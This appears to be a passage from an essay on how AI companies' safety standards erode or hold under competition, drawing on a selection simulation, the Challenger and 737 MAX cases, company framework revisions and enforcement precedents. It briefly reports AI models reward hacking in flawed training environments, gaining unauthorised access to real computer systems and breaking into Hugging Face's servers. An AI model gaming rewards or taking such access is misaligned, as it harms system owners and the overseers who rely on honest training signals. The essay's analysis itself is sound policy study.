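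2. Laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and earn credit for publishing positive results.
3. From time to time an old laboratory closes. The one with the most credit in a random sample of ten then trains a successor, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

The model's formulas show how strongly this favours haste. The careful laboratory below has the level of effort at which the simulation began.

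| Over 100 periods | Careful laboratory (effort 75) | Careless laboratory (effort 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies carried out | 63 | 100 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis appears true | 5% | 67% |
| Positive results published | 8 | 68 |
| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one, so it trains more successors, who work the same way. As a result, average effort in the simulation fell to the minimum without anyone cheating, deciding to be sloppy or needing to copy a rival.

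Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained by publishing. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Replication hurt the typical careless laboratory, but the next generation learned from the top scorers, which were usually careless laboratories that nobody had caught. If each of ten careless laboratories has an even chance of escaping detection, at least one almost certainly will escape.

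Other researchers have challenged this result, which depends on rewarding output alone. In *The natural selection of good science* (2021), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin modelled laboratories that could spend effort on theory to find hypotheses more likely to be true, and found that careful work could then survive even without replication. Smaldino and two colleagues found in 2019 that the decline slows or reverses if funders choose by lottery among proposals that meet a standard of rigour.

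Some evidence also suggests that productive scientists are not more careless than others. Daniele Fanelli, Rodrigo Costas and Vincent Larivière compared scientists whose papers were retracted or corrected in 2010 and 2011 with similar scientists who had neither a retraction nor a correction. Productive researchers were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to correct one. But retractions reveal only the errors that somebody found, and most weak studies are never retracted.

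The model fits AI companies best where the quality of the work is hard to see. Careless training will often produce a worse AI system, which colleagues will notice, but a team that tests carelessly for dangerous abilities will find fewer of them, which looks like good news and gets the product out sooner. If the company gives that faster team more staff, more recruits will learn its methods, much as the successors did in the simulation.

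On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. A cap like this reduces what the most prolific authors gain from haste, but it doesn't reward anyone for taking more care over the papers they can still post.

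### The case for staying ahead

Leaders of a cautious company might conclude from all this that they have to win. If careless developers will build powerful AI anyway, a careful one can do more good at the front, where it can study the most advanced models, influence governments and set an example. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* describes this as a bet that the benefits for safety research and the field's norms will outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. The bet requires the company to track how much it accelerates others and to give up profit when necessary.

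Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how Anthropic's example is supposed to influence other companies. They can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and responsible practices attract talented people. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. He calls this a race to the top, but accepts that it involves a tension, because it works best for the leading company and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

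In the race model, this amounts to adding a reward for safety. With the payoffs in the first table, a reward of just over 0.1 would keep a developer safe if its rival was also safe, but it would take more than 0.3 if the rival was unsafe. Recruits and customers therefore need to reward the first company to adopt safety most, and the reward can be smaller once others have followed.

A careful company might also lead because its researchers are better. Suppose they make it 60% faster, so that it moves at 1.6 and beats an unsafe rival moving at 1.5. Payoff bias would then favour the careful company, and rivals who couldn't tell why it was winning might copy its caution along with everything else. But a rival that copied only the research methods and still skipped the tests would move at 2.4. The race to the top therefore depends on rivals copying the caution too, or on recruits and customers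 noticing when they don't.

Amodei defended the strategy in October 2026 after criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. For example, the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a few organisations that defend against such attacks had access. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

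That is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety. In the race-to-the-top argument, this is part of why a lead is worth having, but Anthropic may not have much of one left. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to have less than a month's lead when it most needs to pause, but also thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

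*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's own list of nine items, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment by the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei regarded the spending as ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

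### Zarkesh's criticism

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team building research infrastructure, and resigned in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the company's founders and staff mean well, but argues that their good intentions add to the difficulty. In Zarkesh's view, people who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety and harder to justify any decision that might let a rival overtake it.

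He sees this in how Anthropic's aims changed. At first its staff were unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Later the company meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also mentions two policies that gave way to competition: Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data. (Keeping data can help a company to detect misuse.)

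Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic's speed is justified only because its competitors are worse, its staff have a motive to keep thinking badly of those competitors. If they thought better of OpenAI, they would have to ask whether their own work had done harm. He thinks this makes it hard for the company to trust competitors enough to agree on a slower pace, and that there will always be reasonable objections to any particular agreement.

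The business analyst Ben Thompson had reached a similar view from outside Anthropic. His *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it favour its business aggressively. Neither he nor Zarkesh can show what Anthropic's leaders would have decided without that belief, since an ordinary company would also have wanted to lead. Zarkesh developed much of his view after leaving, in conversations with people at other companies, who have their own reasons to think well of their employers. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

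### What rivals copied

The race to the top implies that competitors adopt Anthropic's cautious practices, and outsiders can partly check whether they do. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish their own. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so they had more than one reason to write a framework. A framework is also easy to copy, and having one doesn't oblige a company to hold back a profitable model unless the framework's terms are strict and the company's leaders follow them.

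Rivals seem less eager to copy practices that would lose them customers. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough that biologists joke about them. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, competitors sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. In this case caution gave rivals a market advantage, which is the opposite of what the race to the top requires. Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's has had more promising results, since a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. If other companies follow, they may be responding to the government as much as to Anthropic.

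Competitors also copied Anthropic's products. Anthropic released Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. They might well have done so anyway, but a leading company's products also set an example. Any estimate of Anthropic's influence has to include both the safety practices it helped to spread and the commercial race it helped to intensify, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh one against the other.

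Amodei's account of recruits is also hard to test. He doesn't say which practices or companies he has in mind, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. Frontier developers could publish the reasons candidates give for turning down their offers, or researchers could survey the candidates. The pressure Amodei describes is real if many candidates choose an employer for its testing or openness, but probably weak if they mostly choose on pay and the quality of the models.

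One example comes from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which recently published its models' perplexity losses. These measure how well a model predicts text and are among the industry's most closely guarded figures. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. He acknowledges that OpenAI may prefer a pacing method based on this measure because it would suit OpenAI's own position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Still, Anthropic now has to decide whether to follow. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises Zarkesh's view that setting an example has little effect on competitors without trust and cooperation. Publishing comparable figures would show that Anthropic can also learn from a competitor.

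## How a standard loosens while people still profess it

A company under competitive pressure can abandon a safety norm, or it can keep the norm and ask less of it, as a team does when it cuts its month of testing to a week. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalization of deviance: people gradually come to accept a breach of standards as normal because earlier breaches caused no disaster. The process has four steps, which can repeat many times:

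1. An anomaly appears that the existing standard does not allow.
2. People find a reason to accept it, often a technically respectable one.
3. No disaster follows.
4. The accepted anomaly becomes the new baseline, and people judge the next anomaly against that instead of the original standard.

### The Challenger O-rings

Vaughan worked this out by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them against hot gas. The design did not allow any damage to either ring.

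| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | They blamed gaps in the putty that shielded the ring, and kept flying |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings on both boosters | They accepted some erosion, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in tests |
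| January 1985 | Soot had got past the primary rings in two joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had failed to seal, and its backup had begun to erode | NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar flight after flight |

Engineers had data and an argument each time the standard loosened. But within four years it had gone from allowing no damage to allowing damage that reached the backup ring, a standard nobody would have proposed in 1981.

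On the evening of 27 January 1986, with below-freezing weather forecast for the next morning's shuttle launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. Normally, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that pressure from a slipping schedule had gradually reversed this burden of proof. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

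Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove that launching in the cold was unsafe, partly because an O-ring had also leaked on a warm day. The company's managers overruled them after a private discussion. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The evidence that cold damaged the rings was stronger than it looked that night, because the engineers and managers had compared only the flights with damaged rings. When the presidential commission included the flights without ring damage, it found damage on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

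Vaughan concluded that the managers had sincerely believed the launch was safe and had followed their own procedures. If she is right, hiring honest people and making them follow the rules would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

### What a run of successes proves

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, so NASA had 24 successes behind it. Suppose that each launch carries the same independent risk of disaster:

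| Risk per launch | Chance of 25 launches without a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |

If each launch has a 2% risk of failure, a clean record over 25 launches is still more likely than not (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). Such a record is good evidence against a 10% risk but only weak evidence against a 2% risk.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that estimates of the risk at NASA ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Someone who at first thinks 2% and 1 in 100,000 equally likely should still give the 2% figure a 38% chance of being right after 24 successes. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 146 successes in a row. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all, and NASA lost two, or 1.5%.

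The calculation also makes NASA's record look more reassuring than it was, because it assumes that conditions stay the same. At launch the air was about 36°F (2°C), far colder than on any earlier flight. AI developers face this problem with every new model, because the safe release of last year's system is weaker evidence about the safety of a more capable one.

A clean record is much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare catastrophes. If one chatbot conversation in a million led to a visible injury, a billion conversations would produce about a thousand cases, and the developer would probably hear of them. It is dangerous to treat that kind of experience as evidence about rare catastrophes.

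### When a company certifies itself

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a standard can loosen even with a regulator overseeing it. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was faster and spared its customers expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more power over the tail and let it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing judged each change acceptable.

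The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check this work, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis themselves. Some of the agency's engineers objected to how the certification was going, but their managers overruled them, according to a congressional investigation that Barkett and colleagues cite. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that an unrepaired fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix.

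The MAX case fits Vaughan's sequence only loosely. Airlines had flown the plane for less than a year and a half before the first crash, so there was no long series of tolerated failures like the damaged O-rings. The case is better evidence of what happens when the company under inspection supplies the inspectors. Frontier developers have mostly gone further, since they write their own danger thresholds, run the tests and decide whether the results permit a release.

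### Four mechanisms, and how far they apply to AI

Barkett and colleagues compare these two cases with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They draw four mechanisms from the research on such failures and look for each in AI companies:

| Mechanism | How it works | What they see in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines make safety work look like friction, until those urging caution have to prove their case | Rivalry between developers, and between the United States and China |
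| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Passed tests and uneventful releases lower the bar for the next model |
| Structural secrecy | Divided work and layers of management keep warnings from the people who decide | Safety teams whose findings may not reach, or change, release decisions |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | Developers who define, run and enforce their own tests |

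They argue that AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because all four mechanisms operate at once in young organisations that have no mature standard to depart from. But much of their evidence about AI is general. They show that the conditions for drift exist, and acknowledge that they can't prove drift is happening.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a more concrete example. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Under production pressure, human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, which gave them a reason to accept the anomalies. Flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

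Anthropic noticed the wider problem before any catastrophe. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. It suspects the remaining flaws contributed to incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Cases like this matter because the classic studies start from disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that 90% of organisations loosen some standard over the years, and that loosening has no effect on accidents. Someone who picked three disasters at random would still have a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding a loosened standard before all three. To learn how dangerous drift is, researchers also need to study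 organisations that drifted without an accident and organisations that corrected themselves. A review that Barkett and colleagues cite found the same dynamics in 33 studies from five industries, which suggests that drift is common but doesn't show that it usually ends badly.

Loosening a standard can also be right. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It was arguing from the absence of disaster, and as far as anyone can tell, its conclusion was correct.

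### What the companies changed

AI companies publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can date the changes. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed it to holding back models it could not make safe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace a footnote that qualified this commitment. At first, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

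The same revision let Anthropic go six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, unless it sharply scaled up its models sooner. Anthropic said it made the change because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They promised human oversight and respect for international law, which allows military work that the old pledge ruled out.

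In April 2025 OpenAI added its own clause about rivals, saying it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the release had happened, and would lower its requirements only if it judged that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

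That spring and summer, several test reports came late or not at all:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short report about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later. It does not appear to have explained the delay.

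Google and OpenAI exempted these models from the norm of publishing test results, without rejecting the norm itself, by describing them as experimental or not frontier. OpenAI had a fair argument, since a model no more capable than its predecessors adds little new danger. But companies choose these labels themselves, so they also decide when the norm applies.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, dropping the requirement to protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be true, but Anthropic first applied the standard just eight days after narrowing it, which makes it hard to tell whether the company had learned something about the threat or had found one requirement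 too hard to meet.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole framework and dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, yet a long laboratory trial was still inconclusive, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.
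- Governments had acted slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The highest security level in a RAND report it cited was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The company's framework describes a world in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, but adds that this "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of what its rivals might do.

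Before the rewrite, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt the stronger measures if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, published safety goals and a commitment to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost.

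Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think an honest policy was better than a promise nobody expected Anthropic to keep. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

### What held or grew

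Over the same years, more companies began publishing frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 that followed Anthropic. Counting adopters would miss that the best-known framework came to demand less as their number grew.

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the pause and explains that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and that early evidence suggested its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused one stage of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

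OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the company first decided that Astra might be Critical.

Fortune reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause at this level, so the company kept a written promise when doing so was expensive. OpenAI also looked for positive evidence of safety. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier model with its safeguards off tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test and decided what result was good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework. The new text will show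 whether OpenAI must still stop when a model reaches Critical, or can release it with more safeguards.

Anthropic also suspended some work that summer, including its riskier training environments for several weeks. It went further later that year, delaying the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph from Dario Amodei's essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

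*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that no incident prompted the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs, and outsiders can't yet rule that out. If the delay is what Amodei says it is, Anthropic held back a model nine months after giving up its pledge to do so, so a company can evidently stay cautious without a written rule. It can also keep the rule while becoming less cautious. But Anthropic hadn't promised this delay, so nobody could have held the company to it.

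Outside evaluators may be able to check such claims in future. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues fall short of that promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under, which at least lets outsiders see the shortfall. Both companies now have what they call embedded evaluators, but at OpenAI the term already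 means less than Altman promised.

### Telling erosion from learning

A safety framework should change, since models keep gaining abilities that its writers did not foresee. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalization. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about risk. If its standards are eroding, the revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench clauses about competitors.

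The companies' stated reasons, together with the timing, give a first sorting:

| Change | New information about risk | Pressure from rivals or a deadline | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often (October 2024) | Frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones | None stated | Learning |
| Google drops its weapons pledge (February 2025) | None stated | Global competition | Erosion |
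| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals (April 2025) | None stated | Rivals' possible releases | Erosion, limited by conditions |
| Anthropic stops guarding against insiders (May 2025) | A reassessment of the threat | The standard was about to take effect | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February 2026) | Tests had proved ambiguous | Fear of falling behind | Some of each |
| OpenAI pauses and adds monitoring (August 2026) | A break-in and Astra's test results | None stated | Learning |

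Anthropic's clause about competitors closely fits what we would expect if the standard were eroding, since it grew from an emergency exception in a footnote into the organising idea of the policy. Anthropic's risk reports fit what we would expect if the company were learning. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the 2026 rewrite as necessary for flexibility, but a company would want flexibility whether it was learning or letting its standard erode.

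The ambiguity of the tests could have justified stronger commitments instead. If a developer can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it could treat the model as dangerous until it knows more. Anthropic says it applied its existing safeguards as a precaution for this reason. But when it revised its pledge to pause, it used the same uncertainty as a reason to promise less. When a company responds to uncertainty by weakening its commitments, the burden of proof may have shifted, as it did before Challenger's launch.

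A rival's move can sometimes be a good reason to loosen a standard, though. If a competitor has already released an unprotected model that can help people make weapons, another developer's safeguards on an equally capable model prevent less harm. A company that relies on this argument should be able to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, and that its own release would add little risk.

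One rule loosened soon after a rival's launch is weak evidence that competition is eroding the standard, because the timing could be a coincidence. If competitors release important models at random, averaging one a month, there is a 63% chance that at least one release falls within the 30 days before any given revision. Researchers would need to collect many revisions from several companies, have people who don't know the dates judge which ones loosened a rule and which tightened it, and then check whether loosened rules follow rivals' launches more often than tightened ones do.

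## How sanctions, inspection and law keep professional norms in place

A company that interprets its own rules can loosen them while believing it has kept them. Many professions guard against this by letting other people check the work and punish breaches. Enforcement can also make people follow a norm they don't believe in, which teaching and example can't do.

### When a breach doesn't pay

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A self-interested person complies with a rule if

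*qF* > *G*

where *q* is the chance that someone detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of testing, and a regulator can fine it $1 billion. The fine deters the developer only if the chance of paying it is above 10%. At 5%, the expected fine is $50 million, so skipping the tests pays. To deter the developer, the regulator could raise the fine to more than $2 billion or inspect often enough to catch more than one breach in ten.

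In practice, the chance of detection seems to matter more than the size of the fine, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime much better than the severity of the sentence. Fines on companies are also limited, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If nobody could pay for the disaster, the threat of liability afterwards deters too little, so the law has to punish developers for skipping safety tests.

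When someone enforces a norm, its survival depends less on what newcomers think of it. The table assumes that some employees follow a norm willingly and that sanctions deter a given share of the rest.

| Share who comply willingly | Total compliance without sanctions | If sanctions deter half of the others | If sanctions deter 90% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
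| 10% | 10% | 55% | 91% |

If hiring cuts the share of willing followers from 90% to 10%, compliance falls by 80 percentage points without sanctions but by only eight points with strong ones. Sanctions also reassure Bicchieri's conditional followers, who comply when they expect others to. But inspectors retire too, and their successors have to care about the norm. Inspectors also need some independence, which Boeing's employees lacked when they certified the company's aircraft.

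### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied, although nobody could have punished them for refusing.

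The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and researchers would still avoid the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Universities had to set up local biosafety committees, and those that broke the rules could lose federal money. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval. He lost a senior post and several federal grants as a result.

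The rules loosened as evidence came in. In one NIH study, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Biologists also wanted fewer restrictions, and a new industry was forming, so competition may have hastened the change. But the NIH had tested the danger before relaxing the rules, rather than relying on the absence of an accident. The local committees outlasted the people who met at Asilomar, and new biologists now treat committee review as ordinary paperwork.

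The guidelines didn't legally bind private companies, though many chose to follow them. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists could speak freely in the 1970s because most worked in public institutions, but that this had changed as more joined companies.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing a human embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. At an international summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed, but they had no power to enforce this.

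In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected privately, but none warned the public. The news broke when a reporter found the trial's registration online. Scientists condemned He almost unanimously. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally.

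The breach led to stronger enforcement. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. In the United States, Congress had already barred the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials, through a spending-bill clause that it has to renew.

Most of the scientists who drew up the 2015 declaration are still working, so the norm hasn't yet been tested without them. The pressure on it comes from newcomers with private money. In 2025 the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers included Sam Altman and the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had looked at working in countries that allow the procedure, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not go ahead unless research showed that editing was safe. That commitment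 is close to the 2015 declaration's safety condition, but it leaves out the requirement for broad agreement. The threat of losing government grants has little effect on a privately funded company, which can also avoid a national ban by moving to another country.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. According to Barkett and colleagues, staff at the plant had long worked around small faults informally, without systematically reporting them. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had dealt with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island.

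Before the end of the year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, so each had reason to care how the others behaved.

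INPO sends a team of specialists, some borrowed from other utilities, to each plant for about two weeks. The team checks equipment and watches people work, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. At a private annual meeting, the chief executives of all the utilities learn how each plant did. Rees found that executives dreaded being embarrassed in front of their peers. A poor grade also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

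If embarrassment and premiums failed, INPO could go further. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Owners found INPO's opinion much harder to ignore because the regulator could close a plant.

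INPO's founding president left in 1984, and its inspections continued under his successors. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Tighter NRC rules and operators' growing experience also contributed to this improvement. Inspection failed at least once. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

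### How AI differs

In all three cases the norm lasted better once someone controlled a thing that newcomers needed, whether it was a grant, the freedom to practise or affordable insurance. The enforcers also understood the work. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, but differs in other ways that affect the compliance condition:

| | Recombinant DNA | Embryo editing | American nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
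|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | At first, a small number of mostly public laboratories | Potentially any well-equipped fertility clinic | A few dozen utilities in one country | A handful of leading companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Secrecy | Researchers wanted to publish | A clinic can hide the work | Inspectors enter every plant, but keep grades private | Companies keep most training and testing internal |
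| Cost of waiting | Delayed papers | Small, since there is hardly a market yet | Often low, since a well-run plant also produces more | Possibly the lead in a huge market |
| Verification | A committee can inspect the laboratory | Needs a genetic test and the family's consent | Inspectors can watch operators and check equipment | No test reliably proves a model safe |

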